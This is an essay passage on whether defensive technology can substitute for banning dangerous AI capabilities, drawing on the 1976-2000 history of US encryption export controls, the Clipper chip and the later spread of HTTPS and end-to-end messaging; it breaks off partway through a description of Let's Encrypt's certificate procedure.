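# Defensive technology as a substitute for prohibition: the encryption record and dangerous AI capabilities

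## What it means to build a defence instead of banning a capability

A defensive technology is a tool that makes an attack harder, less damaging or easier to recover from, whoever the attacker is. Vaccines and spam filters are examples. A government that fears a dangerous capability can pay for such tools, or it can choose prohibition, which makes it illegal to make, hold, share or export the capability. Milder restrictions, such as licences and access for vetted users, fall between the two, and most governments mix them. The choice is hardest when the capability is easy to copy, because a ban then has to keep working against everyone who could get a copy.

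Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who favour defence over restriction, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nuclear nonproliferation required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was somewhat enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and software needs no comparable material. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering for the research organisation RAND. Of the four, only encryption had no physical asset that a government could control.

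A published AI model is in much the same position. Its abilities are stored in a file of weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given moment. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer releases weights, nobody can recall them, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and users can remove the safeguards far more easily than on a model that stays on the developer's servers.

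Even if a model isn't released, matching its performance gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, according to figures collected in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, where a few developers run enormous computing clusters, from policies aimed at a fixed level of skill, such as enough to help a novice hack the power grid. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-level problem, and any fixed level keeps getting cheaper to reach even as the frontier gets more expensive. Toner compares this to a world in which the uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors would end up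 watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner goes further than some opponents of AI restrictions, who argue only that a ban is unworkable. Her reason is that an unworkable ban leaves the danger unchanged, so someone still has to show that a defence would work.

### The difficulty with encryption as a precedent

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. People who prefer defence to prohibition often cite encryption because governments restricted strong forms of it in the 1990s, and ordinary phones and browsers now rely on them.

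The analogy has a serious weakness. In the encryption dispute, the controlled item was itself the defensive tool, so letting the public have it was close to building the defence. Encryption is mainly used to keep intruders out of other people's data. It can also hide a criminal's messages from the police, which was the authorities' complaint, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files, but it does not get them into the network.

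Releasing a capable AI model and building a defence are separate acts. In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what its designers did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is corrected code that removes it. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities will find them for whoever runs it. The program's owner can then write a patch and an intruder can write an exploit, so releasing the model publicly helps both. A patch protects the people at risk only once they install it.

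Vermeer classes both encryption and AI as dual-use, meaning that they have commercial and military applications, but judges that encryption probably poses smaller national security risks. Both are dual-use, but a government that loses a dispute over a cipher loses some ability to read messages, while one that loses a dispute over an attack-capable model may face more attackers.

How much this matters depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how many resources an attack takes compared with defending against it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out a counterexample to pessimism about this balance in fuzzers, programs that bombard software with malformed inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. They still became core defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems under test.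 Whether AI models will follow the same path is disputed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one to help defend itself during a breach linked to OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a hospital cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware crew, which changes its tactics in a week. Both can be right, since Hugging Face has engineers that a hospital lacks.

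### Three claims that people run together

"Build defences instead" can mean that defence replaces the ban, that it reduces how strict the ban must be, or that a temporary ban allows time to build it. Advocates of restriction and of defence both blur these meanings. Toner noticed that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed on what they mean by it, want a delay of a year or two. Defence proposals such as defensive acceleration (d/acc), the programmer Vitalik Buterin's plan to speed up technologies that favour defence and decentralisation, are much easier to judge once it is clear which of the three claims they depend on.

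Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and that use causes an initial harm and then wider damage. Prohibition acts on development and spread. They call action at the later stages adaptation, and divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access. The company can avoid the attack by making staff contact details hard to find, defend against it by training staff and installing warning tools, and remedy it by planting false documents on its servers so that a successful theft is worth less. Avoidance also includes credible punishment for harmful use, so a society can criminalise the attack while leaving the capability legal.

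The strict substitution claim is that defensive measures can replace prohibition entirely. Even if the capability spreads, society can harden the likely targets and make a ban unnecessary. Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to this view. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, but they allow that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

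Support for the substitution claim would need to come from a case in which attackers could freely obtain the capability and defences kept the harm tolerable. It is hard to show that the defences were responsible, because harm can also stay low when few people want to cause it or when the capability is less useful than people feared. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that guards against part of this problem. The analyst first names the threat and the likely attacker, then establishes how much risk and how much defence existed without open models. After that, the analyst estimates the marginal risk, which is the extra danger that open models add, asks how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the assumptions. Six of the seven published risk studies that the team checked skipped or only partly completed at least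 one step.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two threats and reached opposite conclusions. For automated vulnerability-finding, they judged the marginal risk of open models low and the prospects for defence good. That finding dates from February 2024 and has aged, since the UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recorded some of its largest jumps in AI hacking ability in April 2026. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. For fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. Many of the image models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible, and safeguards on future models would not affect those already released. The failure of a ban is therefore not evidence that a defence will succeed.

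The more modest claim is that better defences allow a looser restriction. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) builds this claim into its rule for releasing a model. The rule compares the exposure a release creates with societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. Exposure depends on what the model can do after tampering, who might misuse it and where people will run it. A release is unacceptable when exposure exceeds what resilience can absorb, so the same model can be safe to publish in one year or country and unsafe in another. A model that crosses a red line still stays unreleased, but the line can move as exposure and resilience change.

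Useful evidence for this claim would measure how much a given increase in defence reduces the harm from a particular capability, but nobody has it yet. Tse and colleagues rely on holistic judgement, and one of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself and so has a stake in where the line is drawn. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) begin the work of measurement by proposing country-level indicators, such as how quickly organisations install patches, how many security professionals a country has and how large its stockpiles of medical countermeasures are. When they tried the method on Australia, they found gaps to fix but could not say whether the country was resilient enough, because no one has defined what would be enough. Bengio and colleagues report little concrete evidence that most resilience measures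 work against AI-related harms. They also warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up over successive releases, so a government that relaxes its rules one model at a time needs to track the total risk.

The remaining view is that a ban gives defenders more time. Toner calls the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know roughly what is coming. Restrictions can lengthen the buffer by delaying general availability, and better forecasting lengthens it by letting defenders start preparing earlier. Anyone who holds this view wants to keep some restriction for a while, so it fits poorly with the claim that defence can substitute for prohibition.

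Whether a restriction gives defenders enough time depends on how long it holds attackers off and how long defenders need. There are decent figures for how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. UK AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier measurements. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October, after Epoch AI found an average of four months for general capability in the spring. These lags run only until a model is published. The largest open-weight models still need substantial hardware and skill to use, as Tse and colleagues note, so a lone amateur can use them later than a well-funded gang can. The figures also come from a market in which developers mostly choose for themselves what to release, so a legal restriction might lengthen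 the lag.

Toner's list for defenders includes retraining the operators of critical infrastructure, stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine. Most of that seems unlikely to fit into seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare. Toner concedes that very fast progress could defeat the strategy, and does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control. The strategy would also fail if defenders did nothing during the delay the ban creates, and Kapoor and Narayanan are gloomy about the US government's record of funding and coordinating this sort of work.

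### Ciphers, keys and export controls

Few defences favour the defender as heavily as encryption does. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number, the key, whose length is measured in bits. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and an attacker with no better method must try them one by one, succeeding on average about halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. A machine that tries a trillion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about a second and every 56-bit key in 20 hours, but would need around 10^19 years for 128-bit keys, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe. These figures assume that the attacker has to search, and a mathematical weakness in the cipher, a bug in the program or a stolen key removes that need.

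With an ordinary cipher both parties need the same key, which is awkward for strangers. Public-key cryptography solves this with a pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps secret. In a small example of the RSA method, the owner multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner holds a private exponent, 7, and recovers the 4 by computing 31⁷ and taking the remainder after division by 33. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the method is safe only while factoring such numbers remains infeasible.

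TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, combines the two techniques. The browser checks that it has reached the genuine site, the two machines use public-key methods to agree on a temporary shared key, and they then use that key with a fast ordinary cipher to encrypt the traffic. Web traffic sent this way is called HTTPS. TLS protects data only in transit, so the company that runs the site can read whatever arrives. With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating users can decrypt the messages, not the company that carries them. A court can order the company to hand over what its servers hold, but that will not include any readable messages.

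An export control requires government permission, usually a licence, to send an item abroad. It can cover software and technical knowledge as well as hardware. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, from ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals, says the purpose is to deny capability to others, and lists advanced semiconductors and cryptography among past targets. Export controls can also affect users at home, because a company that wants to sell one product worldwide may build it to the weaker standard that the licence allows.

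## Controls on encryption and their collapse, 1976 to 2000

Until the mid-1970s, the US government had a near-monopoly on strong encryption. Most of the expertise was in the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, and few private customers wanted a good cipher. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography. They had used no secret material, but the NSA still regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal agency history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes in Stanford's magazine.

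### The letter of 1977

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to host a symposium on the work. Meyer warned that publishing on cryptography could violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules on weapons exports. Reporters at *Science* then discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. Vermeer's history attributes the letter to the agency, but Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) cites a Senate committee's finding that Meyer acted on his own initiative.

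Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but warned Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him if a court disagreed. At the symposium in October, which led to no prosecutions, Hellman presented two graduate students' papers while they stood beside him on stage, because a tenured professor could survive a long court case more easily than they could.

Wallerstein lists several reasons the officials had to worry. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, or learn that their existing ones were weak and replace them. Published research might expose weaknesses in American codes, and the agency was designing equipment it expected to keep in service until 2030. Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that summer, first sought a law restricting cryptographic research but found no support in Congress. The Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two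 inventions, one of them a cheap voice scrambler, and withdrew both in 1978 after protests.

Only a voluntary arrangement survived. Researchers sent their papers to the NSA when submitting them to a journal, and could ignore the agency's advice. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two. Wallerstein doubted that the model would transfer easily to other sciences, since cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year. The arrangement lasted about a decade, until too many people had a use for cryptography.

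The NSA had more success with technical standards. In the 1970s the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from IBM, for unclassified data. Citing declassified documents, Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two settled on 56. Removing eight bits made an exhaustive search 256 times faster. Inman later said the aim was a cipher that could withstand business competitors but not a country that made a dedicated effort to break it.

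### Forty bits

After 1977 the main restrictions were on products. US law treated encryption as a munition, so a company that wanted to sell it abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry that mass-market programs could be exported under lighter rules if they used one of two named ciphers with a 40-bit key. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study commissioned by Congress, found no analytical basis for the number 40 and attributed it to political compromise. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms could usually get stronger encryption, but 40 bits was the limit for ordinary software.

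No law restricted the encryption Americans could use at home, but the export rules still affected them. Netscape sold a boxed browser in the US with keys of up to 128 bits and offered a free download limited to 40 bits, because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans chose the download. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default. The effect was partly deliberate, because the Clinton administration used export rules to influence the home market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

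The licensing system also produced some odd results. One American company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that a website could offer encryption software if it kept the file in a directory whose name changed every few minutes. Intruders copied paper documents and computer files at a multinational's office in China, where the export rules had hampered the installation of file encryption because a Chinese company owned the site.

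Free software was harder to license. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon appeared abroad, and nobody could recall them. By 1992 the program used 128-bit keys. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over a possible illegal export, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges. It was unclear whether the export happened when someone in the US uploaded a program or when someone abroad downloaded it, and the National Research Council's committee could find no formal document that settled the question.

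### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. The NSA feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and hurriedly designed an alternative. Blaze, a cryptographer who worked at AT&T at the time, writes in the memoir *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the company recalled the DES model and replaced it with one built around Clipper, the government's new chip. The administration announced the chip in April 1993.

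Clipper offered users a cipher called Skipjack, which had an 80-bit key and which companies could export freely. In return, the government would keep a way to read the traffic through key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of keys.

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and its own secret "unit key". Two federal agencies each held one component of that key, and neither component was enough without the other.
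2. When two people started a call, their devices agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key to encrypt it.
3. The sending chip then produced a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. This contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the other data to detect errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all such chips.
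4. The receiving chip checked the LEAF and refused to decrypt anything until it had a valid one.
5. Police with a wiretap order recorded the call and the LEAF. They used the family key to read the serial number and took that number to the two agencies. Combining the two components gave them the unit key, which unlocked the session key and so the call.

Adoption was voluntary, and the government hoped to create a market by buying the devices itself. The Department of Justice alone bought 9,000 of the phones at about $1,000 each, according to *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026). Critics asked why a criminal would choose a cipher that the government had announced it could read, and how anyone would protect a database of everyone's keys. The chip also required special hardware just as ordinary software was becoming able to encrypt at almost no cost.

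### Blaze's forged field

NSA officials gave Matt Blaze a prototype card containing a version of the chip for computers, and agreed to let him publish his findings. Blaze wanted to know what stopped someone from using Skipjack without sending a usable LEAF.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that very little prevented a sender from forging the law enforcement access field (LEAF). The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify the encrypted session key inside the LEAF. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, which a random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Senders could test as many strings as they liked on their own cards. At about 38 milliseconds per test, the average search took about 42 minutes, or under 45 seconds with 60 cards working in parallel.

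The recipient needed no modified equipment, because an ordinary device accepted the forged LEAF. Police who intercepted the message and decrypted the LEAF would find a meaningless serial number and no session key.

The attack was of little use for telephone calls, the main target of wiretaps, because few callers would wait 42 minutes for a phone to connect. The delay mattered much less for email or stored files. The attack removed the government's access but left the cipher as strong as before, so it did not expose messages to eavesdroppers. By the same arithmetic, a 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search on one card to about five years, but the 128-bit field had no spare room, so the designers would have had to rework much of the system. Two people who both wanted to avoid escrow had an easier method that no checksum could prevent. The sender left out the LEAF, and the receiver's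 chip generated a valid one to use in its place.

The government's standards institute, NIST (1994), replied that the design had met its basic objective and that no other available technology combined secure communication with lawful wiretaps. That was a reasonable defense for telephone calls. But Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, reported attacks on the Clipper design and on several of its proposed successors, including a software version of escrow, so the problem was not limited to one short checksum. Blaze later judged that a sounder design would also have failed, because the hardware was expensive and the key database was at risk.

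### Breaking keys in public

Meanwhile, outsiders were showing how weak the exportable keys were by trying every possible key until one worked.

| Date | Key | Who | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit | Damien Doligez, a French researcher | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40-bit | An MIT undergraduate | One $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
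| June 1997 | 56-bit DES | Volunteers in the DESCHALL project | Many thousands of ordinary computers, linked over the internet | About 3 months |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |

Doligez targeted an order form that a Netscape browser had encrypted for an online shop. The form contained an invented name and address. The National Research Council reports that he thought many people had access to as much computing power as he did.

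The breaks of 40-bit keys did not by themselves discredit DES, whose 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values. At 830,000 keys a second, the MIT student's computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try them all. The 1998 machine used chips designed for this one task and tested roughly 90 billion keys a second, about 100,000 times as many as the student's computer, for around three times the price. It could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Since a charity could afford such a machine, any serious intelligence service could too, and probably some criminal groups.

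Encryption with 40-bit keys stopped casual eavesdropping, and defenders of the limit could fairly argue that no thief would use an $83,000 computer for eight days to steal one credit card number. But an attacker with a valuable target could record traffic and wait for faster computers to decrypt it, and a product sold in 1995 might stay in use for many years.

### What the controls delayed

Officials told the National Research Council's committee, 13 of whose 16 members had security clearances, that they wanted to delay the spread of cryptography. They did not expect to contain it forever. Licensing also gave the NSA an early look at new products and some influence over them.

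The policy had some success in delaying the spread of encryption. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and foreign companies rarely sold general-purpose software with encryption built in. A government study in January 1996 found no such foreign product. The limits on American software therefore left much of the world with weak encryption or none. The committee concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the worldwide use of cryptography, and the FBI told it that the controls might well have slowed sales inside the US.

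It is hard to say how much of the delay the rules caused. Few Americans used encryption either, though they were free to, and the committee suspected that indifference was part of the reason. Inman said that in earlier years, too, good systems were available but hardly anyone outside governments wanted them. Major powers built their own ciphers, and Vermeer judges that motivated users could still get strong encryption. The controls worked best on people who would use encryption if it came with their software but would not go looking for it. That is a real gain for an agency that intercepts traffic in bulk, because many of its targets are careless. The Department of Commerce found that the controls achieved their purpose, but it defined that purpose as denying exports that would harm US security or foreign policy, which makes the finding nearly circular.

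The same careless people were also vulnerable to thieves and other countries' spies. Some weak export-grade options stayed in later software, where attackers could exploit them long after the rules had changed.

Encryption hindered police wiretaps less than officials had predicted. In 2010, investigators encountered it in six of 3,194 cases, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence, according to the official wiretap report cited in Blaze's memoir. These figures come from a time when few calls or messages were encrypted end to end, and they cover criminal wiretaps, so they don't measure what the NSA lost abroad.

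### Why the controls collapsed

Free software and published research had made a domestic ban impractical. The National Research Council pointed out in 1996 that millions of people already used encryption without escrow and that foreign websites offered more. A user could also encrypt a message before passing it to an escrowed device, and police might struggle to prove that a file was encrypted, since compressed data looks similar. Yet PGP did not end the export rules, which remained in force for more than eight years after its release. Free programs were awkward to use and came with little support, so large companies avoided them.

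Foreign competition was weaker than industry claimed. Critics of the controls often cited a survey by Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The committee read some of the foreign brochures and found a British product that accepted a one-character key and an Israeli one with a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. The surveyors had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products they listed. American products were probably no better on average, but these foreign products posed little immediate threat to Microsoft's sales.

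Companies nonetheless feared losing sales, and about half of their revenue came from abroad. Vermeer finds some evidence that the controls significantly harmed the US software industry, while the National Research Council cautioned that ending them would not guarantee foreign sales. The fear was enough to influence the politics even without proof of lost sales. Whittaker (2024) argues in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* that the administration had staked much of its economic programme on online commerce, which could not work without encryption. Whittaker, who runs the encrypted messaging service Signal, gives activists credit for the eventual liberalisation but notes that powerful technology companies wanted the same thing. The commercial explanation fits the evidence best, because it accounts for why a government that had heard the privacy arguments for years changed its mind.

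Public opposition had more effect on Clipper than on the export rules, because Clipper was voluntary and depended on willing buyers. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against the chip. Few people bought it, and AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could unlock but their own could not. At the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only France and Britain backed the American proposal for escrow.

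The National Research Council's report gave official support to the critics, many of whom had expected its committee to side with the intelligence agencies. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the US and that the government relax export controls without abolishing them. According to the trade publication Tech Monitor, the report said that products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export and that the threshold should rise over time. To replace some of what the police would lose, the committee also wanted more research funding and penalties for using encryption in a crime, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996).

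The administration took only part of this advice. In October 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports, but only for companies that promised to build in "key recovery", a renamed form of escrow, within two years. It dropped that condition in 1998, but by the time the new regulations appeared on December 31, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

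The most important court challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle without getting a licence from the State Department. He argued that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, so requiring a licence was a prior restraint, meaning a demand for official permission before speaking. A federal district court in California agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals court upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The dissenting judge thought that most people use source code to make a computer do something, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech.

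Bernstein's victory, where popular accounts often end, did not last. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the appeals court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing took place. Other judges had ruled for the government. In a case brought by Philip Karn, a court upheld the State Department's decision to allow the export of a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code on it. In a third case, *Junger v. Daley*, an appeals court did hold that source code is protected speech, but only in April 2000, after the liberalisation. The litigation made the controls expensive to defend and their future uncertain, but it never produced a final judgment that forced the government to give them up.

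Pressure from Congress was at least as strong. By 1999 a bill to free most encryption exports had 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, well over half its members. It never reached a vote, partly because two committees rewrote it to keep strict controls, but the administration, which opposed the bill, could see that support for it was growing.

Whittaker also suggests that, as companies began collecting enormous amounts of data about their users, officials may have realised that they could ask for that data and no longer needed to control encryption. Whittaker concedes that there is no hard proof. The timing fits, but it would also fit several other explanations.

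Once good encryption was free and ran on any computer, the government could not have enforced a domestic ban, and compulsory escrow would have been easy to evade. Export controls restricted large companies that obeyed the law, and they continued to do so for years after better tools existed. Lobbying did the most to end these controls, and court cases mattered less. Engineering sometimes served the political campaign, as with the 1998 DES-cracking machine, which was built to win an argument. Still, the government ended the controls by a political decision, so the encryption record gives little support to the idea that a restriction ends once someone has built the defensive tool.

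### The rules of January 2000

The administration had tried to get other countries to control encryption exports too. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum for coordinating export controls, agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, which their earlier rules had not restricted. In September 1999 the US announced that it would allow exports of encryption with keys of any length. Companies and privacy groups complained about the details, and the administration widened the plan before issuing the regulations on 14 January 2000.

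Under the new rules a company could sell retail encryption of any strength to any customer, except in seven countries that the US listed as supporters of terrorism. The company had to submit the product for a single technical review and report some sales of products with keys longer than 64 bits. The administration also eased the rules on source code. In February the Commerce Department reportedly wrote to Bernstein to confirm that he could put his code on his website.

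## From legal encryption to encryption by default, 2000 to 2019

After January 2000, American companies could sell strong encryption almost anywhere, but most web pages were still unencrypted for another fifteen years. According to a history that Monteiro cites, TLS protected only 40% of internet traffic in 2016 and 80% in 2019. Those figures match Firefox's record of page loads, so they probably describe web pages rather than all internet traffic. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) shows that less than 30% of Firefox page loads were encrypted in 2014.

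Shops and banks had used web encryption since the 1990s to protect card numbers and passwords. Arvind Narayanan wrote in 2013 that encryption had spread well for security but slowly for privacy. Encrypting ordinary reading and writing took money and effort, and few people saw the need.

### Why so few sites used HTTPS

A website needs a certificate to offer HTTPS. This is a signed file that ties the site's name to its public key. Without that check, a browser might set up a properly encrypted connection to an impostor. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files, and each browser has a list of the authorities it accepts. In 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one name, and $766 for one that also covered its subdomains, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*. Several of them founded Let's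 Encrypt, the free certificate authority that the paper describes.

Price was only part of the difficulty. One certificate authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to cancel them. The fee became a problem when the Heartbleed bug exposed servers' private keys and many sites had to cancel their certificates at once.

Setting up HTTPS was also tedious. An administrator had to generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the site, pay, sometimes wait for days, and then edit the server's settings. Installation alone often took more than an hour, and the administrator had to repeat the job every year or so. A 2013 study cited by Aas and colleagues found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and that about 13% were so badly configured that some visitors could not open the site. Owners let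 about a fifth of trusted certificates lapse. An expired certificate produces a browser warning that drives visitors away, so an owner who forgot to renew could end up worse off than one who had never tried HTTPS. Many small sites could not use HTTPS at all, because their hosting company controlled the settings and offered no way to switch it on.

Encryption also once slowed servers noticeably. *Case Study #1*, a history of web encryption by the US think tank New America, counts the end of that delay as a key reason for the later growth. *Rigorous statistical analysis of HTTPS reachability* (2017) quotes Facebook's engineers as reporting that they served all the company's HTTPS traffic with software on ordinary processors, so speed was no longer a good reason for at least a large company to avoid encryption.

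The remaining obstacle was indifference. Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025) reports that many people were not convinced they needed HTTPS. The owner of a recipe site, for example, paid for the certificate, while most of the benefit went to readers who would never notice it. Aertsen's master's thesis *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (2016), written outside the Let's Encrypt team, also attributes the slow spread of HTTPS to technical complexity and adverse economic incentives.

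Encrypted email was harder to adopt because both correspondents must set it up before either benefits. PGP had been free since 1991, but setting up encrypted email took technical knowledge most people lack, as Meyer notes in *Why WhatsApp’s Encryption Embrace Is a Landmark Event* (2016).

Some web companies began adopting HTTPS before 2013. In the mid-2000s Gmail let users turn on HTTPS for a whole session instead of just the login page. Google made it the default in 2010, after years of pressure from privacy advocates and a series of attacks from China. A tool called Firesheep then showed how easily someone could break into social network accounts that lacked HTTPS, and Senator Chuck Schumer demonstrated it in a local coffee shop. Other companies began testing HTTPS, mostly as an option.

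### What Snowden disclosed, and who responded

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied from the agency. They showed interception on a larger scale than even people suspicious of the NSA had expected, along with secret efforts to weaken commercial encryption. Under a programme called MUSCULAR, the NSA tapped the private lines between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's.

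HTTPS protected a Gmail message only as far as Google's servers. If Google then copied the message to another building over an unencrypted line, anyone tapping that line could read it.

Companies responded by encrypting their services much more widely, including the links between data centres. New America says they were worried about security and about their reputation with foreign customers. A similar commercial motive had turned the software industry against export controls in the 1990s. In May 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, the standards body responsible for TLS, declared that mass monitoring was an attack and that engineers should design protocols to resist it where possible.

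Encryption of this kind makes it harder for an intelligence agency to collect everything, though a determined agency can still obtain some data. An agency that could once copy the traffic on a cable and read it now has to break into a particular computer, find a flaw in the encryption or ask the company for the data.

### Phones and messages

In late 2014 Apple, Google and WhatsApp each announced stronger encryption by default. Monteiro groups all three under end-to-end encryption, but the new Apple and Google measures mainly concerned data stored on phones. Apple had already built end-to-end encryption into iMessage in 2011. In 2014 it stopped keeping any means of unlocking customers' iPhones, so the police could no longer have the company extract the contents of a locked phone. The FBI's director objected within a month.

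WhatsApp began adding end-to-end encryption on Android phones in 2014 and by April 2016, when it had about a billion users, had extended it to every type of phone it supported. Encryption arrived in an ordinary update, so users did not have to choose it, install anything extra or know what a key was. Once two people had exchanged encrypted messages, the app would not fall back to unencrypted ones. Telegram, a rival that advertised its security, left end-to-end encryption off unless the user selected it.

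WhatsApp took its technology from Signal, an app made by a small group called Open Whisper Systems. The Signal protocol, the set of rules by which phones agree on encryption keys, solves two problems that had troubled encrypted email. The first is that people are often offline. Each phone leaves some public keys on the company's server, and a sender can use them to start an encrypted conversation while the recipient's phone is off.

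The other problem is a stolen key, which in older email systems could open every past message that a thief had recorded. In Signal, each phone computes a new key for every message from a shared secret, using a function that is infeasible to reverse, and then deletes the old key. Someone who steals today's keys therefore can't work out yesterday's, a property called forward secrecy. As the two people reply to each other, their phones also exchange new public keys and mix the result into the shared secret, so a thief who copied the keys once but no longer has access to the phone soon can't read new messages either.

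One weakness is that the server hands out the public keys, so a dishonest operator could supply its own key and intercept messages between two users. The app lets the users compare a security code to check for this.

Meyer points out that the US government had helped pay for this work through the Open Technology Fund, which supports activists living under repressive governments. The US government's own police soon came to regret this defence.

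### How Let's Encrypt automated the certificate

Let's Encrypt was the equivalent of WhatsApp's update for ordinary websites. Two groups had begun separate efforts by 2012, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the other at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. They joined forces in May 2013, a month before the first Snowden stories, and opened the service to the public in December 2015.

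Its certificates are free, and no human being takes part in issuing them. The procedure, called ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment), lets a program on the owner's server do what the administrator used to do by hand:

1. The program registers with Let's Encrypt and supplies a public key, which identifies it in later requests.
2. It sends an order listing the domain names that the certificate should cover.
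3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random token and a choice of challenges for proving control of each name.
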